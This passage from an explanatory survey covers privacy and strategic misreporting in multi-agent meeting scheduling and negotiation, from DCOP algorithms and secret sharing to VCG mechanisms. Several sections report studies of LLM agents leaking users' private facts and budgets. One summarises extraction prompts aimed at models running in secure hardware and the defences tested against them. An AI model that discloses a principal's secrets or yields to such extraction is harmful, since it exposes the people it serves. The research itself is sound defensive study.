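Greenstadt, Pearce and colleagues (2005), in *Experimental analysis of privacy loss in DCOP algorithms*, tested three other algorithms in seven scheduling scenarios with three or four people. These were DPOP, ADOPT and SynchID, a relative of ADOPT whose agents take turns along a chain. They found enough privacy protection to overturn the earlier negative verdict, but still called for more work because of their upper bounds on the possible loss. Greenstadt, Pearce and Tambe (2006) pursue the same question in *Analysis of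 Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Optimization*. The friends' single meeting is a hard case for DPOP because the first message contains one person's row, undisguised.

An algorithm can protect privacy by accident. In both ADOPT and SynchID, agents send sums of several people's gains or costs up a chain or tree. A SynchID agent knows whose entries are in each sum, so it can rule out every calendar that doesn't fit. ADOPT's agents don't take turns, so the receiver may not be able to tell how many people a sum covers. Greenstadt and colleagues had expected SynchID to be more private because it sends fewer messages, but this uncertainty improves ADOPT's privacy.

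*Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Reasoning* (Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues, 2006) concludes more broadly that distributing the computation does not by itself protect privacy better than a central solver does. The agents also have to be unsure about the constraint graph, which records who shares constraints with whom. Hiding these links helps to hide costs, since Chloe can't subtract Ana's row from a sum if she doesn't know that Ana is in it. Three friends arranging one dinner get little of this protection because they all know who is coming.

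Researchers now often assess privacy and speed together, as *Distributed Meeting Scheduling* does for three distributed algorithms. Cryptography can hide the rows themselves, but this usually slows computation.

### Charging agents for what they reveal

VPS scores a negotiation after it ends, whereas the agents in a utilitarian DCOP take privacy into account while they search. Savaux and colleagues add a privacy penalty to the ordinary model for each value an agent might reveal. The penalty applies as soon as the agent proposes that value.

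In their example, three students want to meet in London, Madrid or Rome. Each cell gives the travel cost, followed by the privacy cost of proposing that city.

| Student's home | London | Madrid | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | $70, $80 | $230, $20 | $270, $40 |
| Berlin | $120, $100 | $400, $30 | $190, $10 |
| Brussels | $40, $80 | $280, $30 | $230, $10 |

The agents use a version of DSA, the partly random local method. In the example, the Paris and Berlin agents start by proposing London, and the Brussels agent starts with Rome. Each then considers another city at random and switches to it only if that lowers its estimated total.

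1. The Brussels agent's total is 230 + 10, or $240, and it considers London. It can't tell which of the two cities the group will choose, so it averages their travel costs to get $135. It then adds both privacy costs, 10 + 80, for an estimate of $225. This is lower than $240, so it proposes London.
2. The Paris agent's total is $150. Proposing Madrid as well would raise its estimate to 150 + 100, or $250, so it stays with London.
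3. The Berlin agent's total is $220. Adding Rome would raise its estimate to 155 + 110, or $265, so it stays too.

All three now propose London, with final totals of $150, $220 and $130, or $500 together. In Savaux and colleagues' comparison, agents running ordinary DSA also settle on London, but only after proposing every city. Their totals are $210, $260 and $160, or $630 together. (The paper gives $230 for the Paris student, but its figures add up to $210.) The first method therefore reaches the same choice and saves the students $130 worth of privacy.

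Savaux and colleagues then simulated meetings with ten agents and ten possible times, using 50 random problems for each setting. Agents that took privacy costs into account lost less privacy in both DSA and distributed breakout, another local method. The average cost of the chosen time stayed at 5.11 per agent in DSA and rose slightly in distributed breakout, from 4.33 to 4.55.

Assigning a dollar value to secrets can also help an agent decide when to stop searching. In the example with the professor, each of the three participants rules out a different one of the three possible times, so no time works. A student who reveals all three answers gives up secrets worth $7,000 in pursuit of a $5,000 stipend. Savaux and colleagues describe an earlier model in which agents can abandon a search once the expected gain no longer justifies the loss of privacy.

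The weak point is that people have to put a number on their privacy. Ben would have to say how many points of inconvenience he would accept to keep his hospital appointment secret, which is harder than saying how much he dislikes Tuesdays. Also, if others know that his agent puts off sensitive slots, they can guess that the slots it avoids are sensitive.

### When the agents use ordinary language

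An agent that refuses Monday morning in ordinary language might add that Ben has a scan then. The simple score would be the same as for a bare refusal, because it counts only what the message reveals about his availability.

Under contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, passing on information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A doctor may discuss Ben's scan with another doctor who is treating him, but not with his employer. The information is the same in both cases, so judging a disclosure requires knowing who is telling whom, and why.

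In the Netflix anecdote, a user had his Instinct assistant ask his sister's assistant for her Netflix code. Under VPS, handing over the code would be a complete loss of that secret, but under contextual integrity it may be fine if the siblings share an account.

Wang and Jiang (2026) based a benchmark called AgentSocialBench on this theory. It has 352 invented scenarios with rules about who may learn what. In one, Sarah is having chemotherapy while her friends plan a hike. Her agent is allowed to say that she prefers a short, shaded trail. Mentioning medical reasons counts as a partial leak, and naming chemotherapy counts as a full one.

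The researchers tested eight models without privacy instructions. Depending on the model, agents of different users leaked 14% to 29% of the private facts when they dealt with each other. Agents competing for something such as a job leaked only 8% to 10% of their own users' facts. Leakage was worst, at 40% to 67%, among agents that served the same person, such as a health agent briefing a social agent. The models were apparently more careful when talking to strangers than when passing information from one part of a person's life to another. An assistant that has someone's medical mail and also writes to their friends has to handle the same kind of transfer.

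Detailed privacy instructions did little to reduce overall leakage. Wang and Jiang gave the agents rules for sensitive topics, a list of vaguer phrases to use and a checklist for before they shared anything. Leakage fell only from 36% to 32% in the two-party scenarios and rose from 11% to 13% in the larger groups. The instructions did reduce the worst leaks: 77% to 93% of the facts that agents had stated outright became partial leaks or disappeared. But 10% to 20% of the facts that agents had not mentioned before became partial leaks. For example, an agent that would have said nothing about someone's diet now wrote that the person had "some health considerations that affect meal choices." Wang and Jiang call this the abstraction paradox.

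The overall rates understate how useful the instructions were. A vague reference to Sarah's health counts as much as naming her cancer, so turning a full leak into a partial one doesn't lower the rate. The evaluating model also marked agents down for phrases that the instructions had recommended. Wang and Jiang reply that the model wasn't given the instructions and that such phrases do make the secret easier to guess. The second point seems right for Sarah, whose friends might never have wondered about her health. The researchers suggest telling agents not to mention the topic at all, but did not test this.

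Agents also continued to reveal secrets through combinations of individually harmless details. In one of the benchmark's examples, an agent asks for flat routes under a kilometer, rest stops every 200 meters and no exposure to cold. It never mentions an illness, but the other agent can easily infer one.

### Shopping in character

Such inference matters even more when the other side sets the price. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) had one AI agent buy wireless headphones from another that offered five models, priced from $49.99 to $399.99. After each agent had taken up to four turns, a third agent read the transcript and estimated the most the buyer would pay. The study ran 60 conversations for each combination of six levels of willingness to pay, from $50 to $500, and two kinds of instruction.

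Some buyer agents received a description of their customer, such as a graduate student on a very tight budget or an audiophile with an expensive sound system, but no dollar figure. The average estimate of the customer's limit was $88 for the student, whose intended limit was $50, and $510 for the audiophile, whose intended limit was $500. Across all six customers, the estimates rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar of the intended limit.

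The other buyer agents received only an exact budget and an instruction to keep it secret. Average estimates of their budgets ranged only from $111 to $222, rising by 21 cents for each additional dollar of actual budget.

Alavi and Nozari call the cause "role coherence", meaning that an agent shopping for a student behaves as a student would. In a sample conversation, the student's agent asks whether better noise cancellation is worth another $40. The audiophile's agent asks about lossless sound and doesn't object to a price of $399.99. To check whether the estimates depended on money words in the descriptions, the researchers wrote new ones without any, and the slope fell only to 0.85. They also removed every mention of jobs, possessions and lifestyle from the original transcripts, and the slope was still 0.93.

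The amounts are less certain than the slopes suggest. The researchers chose the limits themselves, and their three descriptions of a customer with a $300 limit produced average estimates of $290, $386 and $480. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played every part, so the estimating agent may have shared the buyer agent's stereotypes about students and audiophiles. The estimates also relied on the quoted prices. When the researchers removed all dollar amounts from the transcripts, the average estimate for the audiophile rose to $1,390, although the six customers stayed in the right order. A real seller would not have that difficulty because it knows its own prices.

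Alavi and Nozari conclude that no instruction to the buyer agent can prevent this leak, because the agent reveals the customer's budget by doing its job well. Their experiment doesn't test that, since no agent received both a customer description and an order to keep the budget secret. Unlike the others, the agents with secret budgets had the order and lacked a description, and either difference could explain why their budgets were harder to guess.

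The edited transcripts don't settle the matter either, because they show that hiding who the customer is does little good if the agent still shops in the same way. An instruction can change how the agent shops. For example, it could require the agent to ask the same ten questions for every customer, request details of all five models and make no comment on prices. A proper test would use the same customer descriptions with and without such an instruction, and measure both how well the headphones suited the customer and how well the seller could guess the budget. Wang and Jiang's results give some reason to doubt that a general request for discretion would be enough, since their agents stopped stating secrets but kept hinting at them.

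Alavi and Nozari propose changing the system around the agent instead. An intermediary could turn the customer's description into a generic request before the agent contacts the seller, the agent could present different profiles in different sessions, or many buyers could shop through a shared service so that the seller can't link a conversation to one person. They have not tested any of these, and all three would make the shopping less personal. The purchase would still reveal something about the customer. If she hears about a better pair at $89.99 but buys the one at $49.99, the seller has a fair idea of her limit, even if her agent never mentioned money.

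## Computing an agreement without showing the inputs

In the methods described so far, Ana's agent has to show at least part of her row to Ben's agent, Chloe's agent or a central planner. Cryptographers have ways to avoid this. In 1982, Andrew Yao showed how two millionaires could find out who is richer without revealing how much money they have. His solution grew into a field called secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result from their private numbers and learn nothing about one another's numbers except what they can infer from the result.

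### Adding costs that nobody can see

In additive secret sharing, each agent splits its number into random pieces and gives one piece to each participant. The three friends' agents can do this modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any sum. To split Ana's cost of 2 for Monday afternoon, her agent picks two random numbers, 57 and 21, and then chooses 24 as the third piece so that the sum is 102, which is 2 modulo 100. Ben's and Chloe's agents split their costs the same way.

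| | Piece for Ana's agent | Piece for Ben's agent | Piece for Chloe's agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's cost, 2 | 57 | 21 | 24 | 102 |
| Ben's cost, 4 | 30 | 50 | 24 | 104 |
| Chloe's cost, 1 | 88 | 5 | 8 | 101 |
| Total modulo 100 | 75 | 76 | 56 | 207, or 7 |

Each agent adds up the pieces in its own column and announces the result. The three results add up to 207, so the total cost of Monday afternoon is 7.

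Ben's agent has seen only one piece of Ana's cost, the random number 21. Even if it also learns the piece Chloe's agent received, Ana's cost could still be anything from 0 to 99, depending on the piece her own agent kept. Participants can learn more from the published total. Ana can subtract her 2 from 7 and learn that the others' costs add up to 5. If Ben and Chloe tell each other their costs, they can work out Ana's exactly. With only two participants, each could work out the other's cost from the total.

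### Comparing totals and handling vetoes

The friends only need to know which slot has the lowest total, not the totals themselves. Suppose the agents have also split their costs for Tuesday morning into shares. These costs total 9, and the agents' column sums are 12, 40 and 57. Each agent subtracts its Tuesday sum from its Monday sum, which gives 63, 36 and 99 modulo 100. These add up to 198, which is 98 modulo 100. If every real total is below 50, a result of 50 or more means the difference is negative, so Monday afternoon has the lower total.

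Announcing the three differences would reveal that the margin is 2 points. The agents can avoid this with a garbled circuit. They write the comparison as a network of simple logic gates and encrypt each gate's table of inputs and outputs. They can then work through the network without seeing the values inside it, and learn only the final yes or no. Tassa and colleagues timed a comparison of this kind at 0.5 milliseconds for 5 agents and 3.6 milliseconds for 19. The preparation took another 7 to 135 milliseconds, but agents can do it before they know their numbers. With more than two slots, a larger circuit can find the slot with the lowest total and output only that slot, which keeps the ranking of the others secret.

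Arithmetic modulo 100 has no infinity, so a veto has to be a finite number. If a veto counted as 50, two vetoes would add up to 100, which is 0 modulo 100, and would disappear from the slot's total. A veto has to be larger than any possible total of ordinary costs, and the modulus has to be more than twice the largest possible total including vetoes. If nobody's ordinary cost exceeds 10, the friends can count a veto as 31 and work modulo 200. The circuit also checks that the winning total is below 31 and otherwise reports that no slot works, without showing who vetoed what.

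### DPOP with disguised messages

Interlocking meetings are harder, because a circuit that covers every possible schedule soon becomes too large. Léauté and Faltings (2014), in *Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making*, instead disguised the messages in DPOP, an algorithm in which agents arranged in a tree send costs up and decisions back down. Their versions handle only yes-or-no constraints, but can be extended to costs with more computation.

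P-DPOP, the fastest version, replaces names and slots with random codenames and adds large random numbers to the entries in each message. An agent further up the tree knows these numbers and subtracts them later. Adding them works only for messages that depend on at least two agents' choices. Ana's message depends only on the slot that Ben's agent picks, so her agent can disguise only the size of the forbidden entries. If it sends (0, 0, 0, 730957), Ben's agent can still see which three slots she can make. Léauté and Faltings point out that the receiver can't tell whether such a message describes one person or a whole group further down the tree, but this does little to protect Ana because Ben knows who is coming.

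Another version, P³ᐟ²-DPOP, also hides each agent's final decision from its neighbors. This doesn't help when scheduling a meeting, since everyone who attends has to know the time.

P²-DPOP uses homomorphic encryption, which lets an agent calculate with encrypted entries that it can't read. Ben's agent adds his vetoes to Ana's encrypted row and passes the result to Chloe's agent, which can decrypt an entry only with the help of all the other agents. To find a workable slot with few decryptions, Chloe's agent repeatedly halves the list of slots. It checks whether either Monday slot works (yes), then whether Monday morning does (no), which leaves Monday afternoon. But Chloe is free on Monday morning, so her agent learns that Ana or Ben must have ruled it out. An older algorithm by Marius Silaghi, MPC-DisCSP4, avoids this leak. Its agents shuffle the encrypted list of possible schedules before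 they choose one, and reverse the shuffle afterward.

Léauté and Faltings tested these algorithms on two-person meetings among three people, with eight slots and a ten-minute time limit. P²-DPOP and MPC-DisCSP4 could schedule no more than four meetings. P-DPOP was 10 to 100 times faster and took only slightly longer than ordinary DPOP, although it sent about ten times as many messages. Newer computers would allow more meetings, but probably not many more, because the work grows exponentially with the number of interlocking meetings.

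### When agents compare notes

Léauté and Faltings assume that the agents are "honest, but curious", meaning that they follow the procedure but try to learn what they can from it. The two researchers also assume that agents don't pool what they learn, which is a strong assumption if Ben and Chloe talk every day.

Tassa and colleagues designed PC-SyncBB to withstand some collusion. It is a private version of SyncBB, the search in which agents pass along a partial schedule. The agents hold the partial schedule's cost and the best cost found so far as secret shares, and use a garbled circuit to compare the two costs.

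The agents also need to split costs that depend on two agents' choices, without either agent learning what the other chose. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents both have the table of these costs. Ana's agent sends Ben's agent an encrypted list with a 1 for its current choice and a 0 for every other option. Ben's agent uses the list to calculate, in encrypted form, the cost of their two choices minus a random number, and sends back the result. Ana's agent decrypts the result and keeps it as its share, while Ben's agent keeps the random number. The two shares add up to the cost, which neither agent has seen. Each agent also tries its options in a secret random order, so the others can't tell which option it has reached.

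PC-SyncBB hides costs, final choices and nearly everything about who shares constraints with whom, but the list of participants is public. The privacy guarantee holds as long as fewer than half the agents collude. Two colluding agents out of five would learn nothing extra, but in a group of three, Ana has no guarantee if Ben and Chloe collude.

This protection makes the search much slower. On random problems with seven agents and six options each, an earlier private version that fails if two agents collude was about 100 times slower than ordinary SyncBB, and PC-SyncBB was about 100 times slower than that version. With a 30-minute limit, Tassa and colleagues tested random problems with up to nine agents. Léauté and Faltings also object that a private search's running time reveals information. How long a search for a meeting takes depends on how full people's calendars are, whereas DPOP does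 the same amount of work however full they are.

### A model that reads everything and keeps nothing

Cryptographic methods need numerical constraints, but people often state theirs in sentences. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model as the trusted third party. The participants agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on the model's inputs and outputs. The model reads everyone's information, gives its answer and retains nothing.

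For the friends, the permitted answers could be the four slots and "none." One choice among five options carries at most 2.3 bits, so the model couldn't explain why Ben is busy even if someone tricked it into trying. It could still use its choice of slot as a signal.

Shumailov and colleagues tested one such model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on a puzzle with an exact answer. They asked it whether a graph coloring was valid, meaning that no two linked points had the same color, and it was right only 35% of the time. The model is long outdated, but they also noticed that it was better at writing code to check the coloring than at checking it directly. It would be sensible for the friends to use the model to turn their sentences into costs and an ordinary program to add up the columns.

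Whoever runs the model could secretly keep a copy of what it reads. Most designs therefore use a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that encrypts its memory and shuts out the rest of the machine, including the owner's software. The chip can also sign a record of exactly which program is running, called an attestation, and Ana's agent can check it before sending anything.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built the first working system of this kind, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one of their tasks, several parties submitted private sets of documents and were supposed to learn only which categories all the sets had in common. Secure hardware doesn't stop a model from repeating private information in its answer. When given prompts designed to extract that information, the undefended models leaked it in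 49% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the task. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist these prompts and had a second model check every answer and rewrite it when needed. This reduced the leak rate to 4% or less.

A checked answer took about 11 seconds, or 40 if it needed rewriting, compared with 2 or 3 seconds for an unchecked one. Running a model of similar size with cryptography alone takes about five minutes per token (roughly a word or part of one).

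The true leakage is probably higher. The automatic tool Duddu and He used to mark secrets detected only names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers, so a revealed diagnosis wouldn't have counted. They also used the same model, Qwen3-8B, both to check the answers and to judge whether any paraphrased secrets remained, so if it missed a hint the first time, it could easily miss it again.

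### Bargaining inside secure hardware

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting both sides' agents negotiate inside the secure hardware. In its example, an inventor has to describe an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. The inventor's agent can describe the idea safely if the program deletes everything when the agents fail to reach a deal. Deletion doesn't protect a secret during the negotiation, though, so a buyer's agent that admits it can pay $100 may still end up paying more than if it had kept that limit private.

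Since secure hardware sometimes fails, Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among machines from different providers, so that k of them would have to collude to read it. Suppose each colluding provider has a chance p of detection, and detection leads to a penalty C for each of them. They all escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and each then gains an equal share of the secret's value. Collusion doesn't pay if that value is at most

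k × C × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ.

With three providers, a penalty of $1 million and a 50% chance of detection, the limit is $21 million. With a 5% chance, it falls to about $500,000.

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that a provider could carry out. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a device costing less than $1,000 can read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD secure hardware, including attestation keys from fully updated machines. With those keys, an attacker can run a model without protection and still convince users that it is secure. SecurityWeek notes that the attack requires physical access to the server, so the main risk comes from whoever houses the machine. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem. Duddu and He's system relies on Intel's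 technology, and their analysis excludes such attacks.

Agents also have to respond sensibly to evidence about whether their environment is secure. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models try to sell inventions and scored how much they disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The average was 0.30 when the prompt said that the environment wasn't secure and 0.45 when it said that it was. A simulated attestation that confirmed the environment was secure raised the average only to 0.47, while one that failed lowered it to 0.09. The confirmation raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.24 to 0.64 but lowered GPT-4o's by 0.53.

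A dishonest counterparty could therefore get most of the extra disclosure just by claiming the conversation was secure. Ana would be safer if ordinary software checked the attestation and withheld her data when the check failed, so the decision didn't depend on the model's judgment.

### Whom Ana has to trust

| Design | Whom or what Ana has to trust |
|---|---|
| Ordinary central planner | Its operator, with everything she submits |
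| P-DPOP and P²-DPOP | The other agents, to follow the steps and not pool what they learn |
| PC-SyncBB | All the agents to follow the steps, and more than half of them not to collude |
| A fixed program in secure hardware | The chip's maker, whoever houses the machine, and whoever checked the program |
| A language model in secure hardware | All of these, and the model's resistance to prompts that try to extract her data |

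The cryptographic designs need no outsiders, but they rely on the good behavior of Ben and Chloe, the people Ana is hiding her calendar from. With secure hardware, she doesn't have to trust either of them, but she does have to trust strangers, such as the data center's staff. Secure hardware is probably better for a meeting among friends, because the staff have little reason to look at her calendar. Two companies negotiating a merger might reasonably prefer cryptography, because their secrets could be valuable enough to motivate a physical attack on a server.

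### What the result still reveals

Even a perfect method can't hide what people can infer from its result. If the agents announce Monday afternoon, everyone learns that all three friends can attend then. Léauté and Faltings call such facts semi-private, because any correct algorithm may reveal them.

Repeated runs can reveal much more. Suppose Chloe's agent enters a cost of 0 for Monday morning and vetoes the other three slots. If the result is that no slot works, Ana or Ben must be busy on Monday morning. Chloe's agent could do the same for each slot and learn in four runs exactly when both of them are free. The friends could prevent this by allowing only one run per meeting, but then they couldn't run the calculation again when an airline cancels Ana's flight.

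The inputs can also be false. Ben's true cost for Monday afternoon is 4, but his agent can split a cost of 7 into random pieces instead. It can also share the true 4 and then announce a column sum of 79 instead of 76, which also raises the total for Monday afternoon to 10. In an open negotiation, Ana might have remembered Ben saying that Monday afternoons were fine and questioned his 7, but when the costs are secret, she never sees it.

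## Misreporting preferences and mechanisms that discourage it

If Ben's agent falsely reports that Monday afternoon is impossible, Tuesday morning is the only slot left. Ben's cost falls from 4 to 1, but the group's total cost rises from 7 to 9. Neither a trusted planner nor any of the distributed methods prevents this, because they all rely on the costs and vetoes that the agents report. Ben has a reason to tell a loyal agent the truth, but the agent may then send the false veto for him.

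Ben could also move the meeting by claiming a cost of 7 for Monday afternoon, but only if the others don't exaggerate too. If Ana's agent raised her cost for Tuesday morning from 5 to 20, Ben would have to claim more than 21. A veto would work whatever costs the others claimed, but it is riskier. If Tuesday morning then became unavailable, the friends could still meet on Monday afternoon if Ben had claimed a cost of 7, but not if he had vetoed it.

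*A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System* (Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1994) describes blocking acceptable slots as the typical lie in scheduling and compares it to the game of chicken, in which each driver hopes the other will swerve. Suppose Ana and Ben would each lose 10 points if they missed the meeting. If Ana expects Ben to lie, her agent can announce first that Tuesday morning is impossible, and Ben then does best to accept Monday afternoon. But if both agents send their false vetoes at the same time, no slot is left and Ana and Ben each lose 10 points.

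### Why a better voting rule is not enough

The friends might look for a way of combining their reports that never rewards a lie. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this is nearly hopeless. Their theorem covers every rule that meets four conditions:

- The rule picks one option from people's reports, without chance or payments.
- At least three options can win, depending on the reports.
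- Each person may have any ranking of the options.
- Nobody can ever get an option they like better by misreporting.

Every such rule is a dictatorship, in which the same person always gets their favorite among the options that can win. The theorem still applies when agents report costs instead of rankings.

Relaxing one of the conditions can help. With only two options, nobody has a reason to lie in a majority vote. Drawing lots also helps if the winner picks from a fixed list of slots, because the winner then has no reason to name anything but their favorite. But if the winner may pick only from slots that nobody has vetoed, Ben can again veto Monday afternoon and get Tuesday morning, no matter who wins the draw.

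Some rules also remove the incentive to misreport when people's preferences follow a simple pattern. Suppose each friend has one ideal time and likes other times less the further they are from it. If the ideal times are 1:00, 3:00 and 4:00, the group can meet at the middle one, 3:00. The person who wants 1:00 can't pull the meeting earlier by claiming to want 9:00 in the morning, because 3:00 would still be the middle time. Few real calendars fit this pattern. For example, a lunch appointment can make noon worse than both 11:00 and 1:00.

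In *Incremental Mechanism Design*, Conitzer and Sandholm suggest starting with a rule that people can manipulate and repairing it step by step. They point out that an agent with limited computing power may be unable to find its best lie. This could discourage lying in a large scheduling problem, but Ben's agent only has to think of one veto, which takes little computation.

### Charging people for the harm they cause

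The theorem doesn't apply to rules with payments. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism charges each person for the loss they impose on everyone else through the preferences they report. Its simplest form is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the top two bids are $100 and $70, the winner pays $70, which is what the runner-up loses by not getting the item. The winner can't lower that price by bidding less, and would lose the auction by bidding below $70.

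For a meeting, each person's payment is

(the others' total cost in the chosen slot) − (the others' total cost in the slot that suits them best).

To find the second figure, the planner ignores the person's costs and vetoes and looks for the best slot again. If everyone is honest, the friends meet on Monday afternoon and pay as follows:

| Who pays | Best slot for the other two | Their cost there | Their cost on Monday afternoon | Payment |
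|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Tuesday afternoon | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | Monday morning | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Chloe | Monday afternoon or Tuesday morning | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Ben's own cost of 4 and his payment of 2 add up to 6. If he falsely vetoes Monday afternoon, the meeting moves to Tuesday morning, where Ana's and Chloe's costs total 8. His payment rises to 8 − 1, or 7. Adding his own cost of 1 brings his total to 8, so the lie makes him 2 points worse off.

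No other lie would do better. Ben's cost plus his payment always equals the group's total cost in the chosen slot, minus 1. He can't change the 1, because it depends only on Ana's and Chloe's reports, so he does best when the total is as low as possible. The planner already chooses the slot with the lowest total if he reports his true costs. This holds whatever Ana and Chloe report, so Ben's agent doesn't have to guess their reports.

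In *M-DPOP*, Petcu, Faltings and Parkes (2008) call VCG the only known general-purpose method for optimizing when people have private information and selfish aims. They cite Kevin Roberts's 1979 theorem that the only useful truthful mechanisms belong to the VCG family, unless preferences have some known structure, such as everyone preferring earlier meetings. Mechanisms in this family all choose the outcome by something like total cost, though they can give some people's costs more weight than others'.

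### Where the payments go

The friends pay 5 points in all, and refunding the points in equal shares would give Ben a reason to misreport. Suppose each friend gets back a third, about 1.67 points. If Ben reports a cost of 5 for Monday afternoon instead of 4, the meeting stays where it is, because the total of 8 is still below 9, and his own payment stays at 2. But Ana's payment rises from 3 to 4 and Chloe's from 0 to 1, so the friends now pay 7 points in all and Ben gets back about 2.33.

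One remedy is to give the money to someone whose preferences don't count. If the friends ignore Chloe's costs and let her keep the payments, Ana pays 4 points and Ben pays 2 for a meeting on Monday afternoon, and neither can gain by lying. However, Ana's and Ben's costs alone total 6 in both open slots, so the planner could pick Tuesday morning, which is worse for the three of them together. Economists have designed subtler schemes that refund part of the money to each person, based only on what the others reported.

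VCG is also vulnerable to people who lie together. Ana pays 3 points because Ben and Chloe would have liked Tuesday afternoon. If Chloe reports her cost for that slot as 4 instead of 2, Ana's payment drops to 1. The meeting time doesn't change and Chloe still pays nothing, so she and Ana can split the 2 points saved at no risk. One person posing as several can do the same alone.

Most people would find these charges strange even if everyone reported honestly. Ana pays because of her flight, and Ben pays because he has to be at the hospital on Monday morning. Chloe pays nothing because she can make every slot. The charges are logical, since the others give up better times to accommodate Ana and Ben. But they would fall on whoever has the least freedom to choose a time, such as people who are ill or look after small children. If the meeting is worth less than 6 points to Ben, he would be better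 off not attending.

### Bargaining over a price

Money is already part of a sale, so charging for harm sounds less odd there. But under VCG, the buyer's payment can be less than the amount the seller receives. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $70, the buyer pays only $70, the value the seller gives up, while the seller receives $100, the value the buyer gains, so somebody else has to supply the missing $30.

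Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when one buyer and one seller bargain over a single item, no procedure can guarantee a sale every time the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The theorem applies when both sides take part voluntarily and no outsider adds money. It assumes that each side privately knows what the item is worth to them, while the other side knows only the range of possible values and how likely they are. The two values are independent and vary continuously, and their ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile.

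The loss occurs because each side tries to get a better price. Suppose each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Both name a price in secret, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In a well-known equilibrium, a buyer who values the item at $90 offers about $68, and a seller who values it at $70 asks for about $72. They don't trade, even though trading would gain them $20 in total. In this equilibrium, trade happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25, and the two sides capture about 84% of the possible gains on average. Under the theorem's conditions, no procedure can capture a larger share when values are distributed this way.

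If both sides' limits are private, some negotiations will fail even when there are terms both sides would accept, so better agents can't prevent every failure.

### Points instead of money

Ephrati and colleagues adapted VCG payments to office meetings by replacing money with "convenience points." Everyone in the organization gets the same allowance at regular intervals. For each meeting, people assign points to the possible times, up to the number they have. The system picks the time with the most points and taxes each person for the harm their choices cause the others. The system discards the points it collects, so someone who often gets their way has less influence over later meetings.

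In their worked example, one person gives 5 points to the evening and another gives 4 to midday. A third gives 7 points to the morning and 4 to midday. Midday wins with 8 points, against 7 for the morning and 5 for the evening. Without the third person, the evening would have beaten midday by 5 to 4, so that person pays a tax of 1 and has a gain of 3. If they hide their 4 points for midday, the morning wins, but their tax rises to 5 and their gain falls to 2.

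Ephrati and colleagues also describe two variants. In the simplest, people rate each hour of their calendar once for all meetings. This takes less effort, but people can't indicate that they would happily see one colleague in the evening and dread seeing another. In the most complex, people rate whole schedules. This can find better combinations of meetings, but the number of schedules soon becomes unmanageable.

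The system guarantees that people do best by reporting their preferences truthfully at each scheduling step, whatever others do. To do this, it removes their veto: it reads everyone's calendar, decides which slots are open and requires people to attend. Ben could protect his hospital appointment only by entering it in the system beforehand or by bidding points, and he might not have enough. The system also has to prevent people from trading points, and it assumes that a point is worth roughly the same to everyone.

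A more private version doesn't require people to share their calendars. Whenever the system schedules a meeting, it gives each participant a digitally signed receipt. To rule out a slot for a later meeting, a participant has to show a receipt for that time. A false veto fails because the participant has no receipt, provided that someone else has declared the slot. If everyone hides the same slot, it is left out, so being honest is now the best strategy only if the others are honest too. Ben's real veto would also fail, because the hospital doesn't issue the company's receipts.

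The proof also treats a point lost to tax as equal to a point of convenience. This is doubtful, because points are useful only for influencing later meetings. An employee in her last week has no use for leftover points, so she may as well bid them all to get the times she wants.

### Payments without a planner

Running VCG as a distributed algorithm gives agents a new way to cheat. Besides altering Ana's costs as it passes them on, Ben's agent could interfere with the calculation of his payment. M-DPOP addresses this by excluding each agent from the calculation of its own principal's payment.

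The agents first run DPOP as usual and settle on Monday afternoon. They then solve the problem again once for each person, leaving out that person's preferences. Without Ben's preferences, the agents for Ana and Chloe would choose Monday morning. Ana's agent tells a bank that she is 2 points worse off with Monday afternoon, and Chloe's reports no difference, so the bank charges Ben 2 points. When Ana's preferences are left out, Ben's agent reports a loss of 4 points and Chloe's a gain of 1, so the bank charges Ana 3 points. Solving the whole problem again for every participant would take too long in a large organization, but much of the first calculation remains valid, and the agents could reuse up to 87% of the effort in simulated meeting problems.

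M-DPOP is a faithful protocol. If all the other agents follow it, no agent can gain by lying about its costs, departing from the specified computation or changing the messages it passes on, whatever the others' costs are. This guarantee is slightly weaker than that of VCG with a trusted planner, where honesty is best even if others lie.

Petcu and colleagues state the assumptions behind the mechanism. A trusted bank must be able to receive messages from each agent and collect the payments. Nobody may take part under several names. Ending up with different times for the same meeting must be so bad for the agents that none of them would cause it. Finally, an agent must follow the protocol whenever it has nothing to gain by departing from it. Ben's agent gains nothing by reporting Ana's payment correctly, so the bank relies on it to do so without an incentive, and an agent acting for someone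 with a grudge could overcharge her.

The payments can also take up much of the benefit the agents gain. In the meeting simulations, they amounted to as much as 35% of the total benefit of the best schedule, and the bank keeps all of them. *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (2025) extends the idea of faithful protocols to a broad class of algorithms that approach the best solution in small steps. These algorithms suit quantities that vary continuously, such as an amount of electricity.

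### Adding a price for privacy

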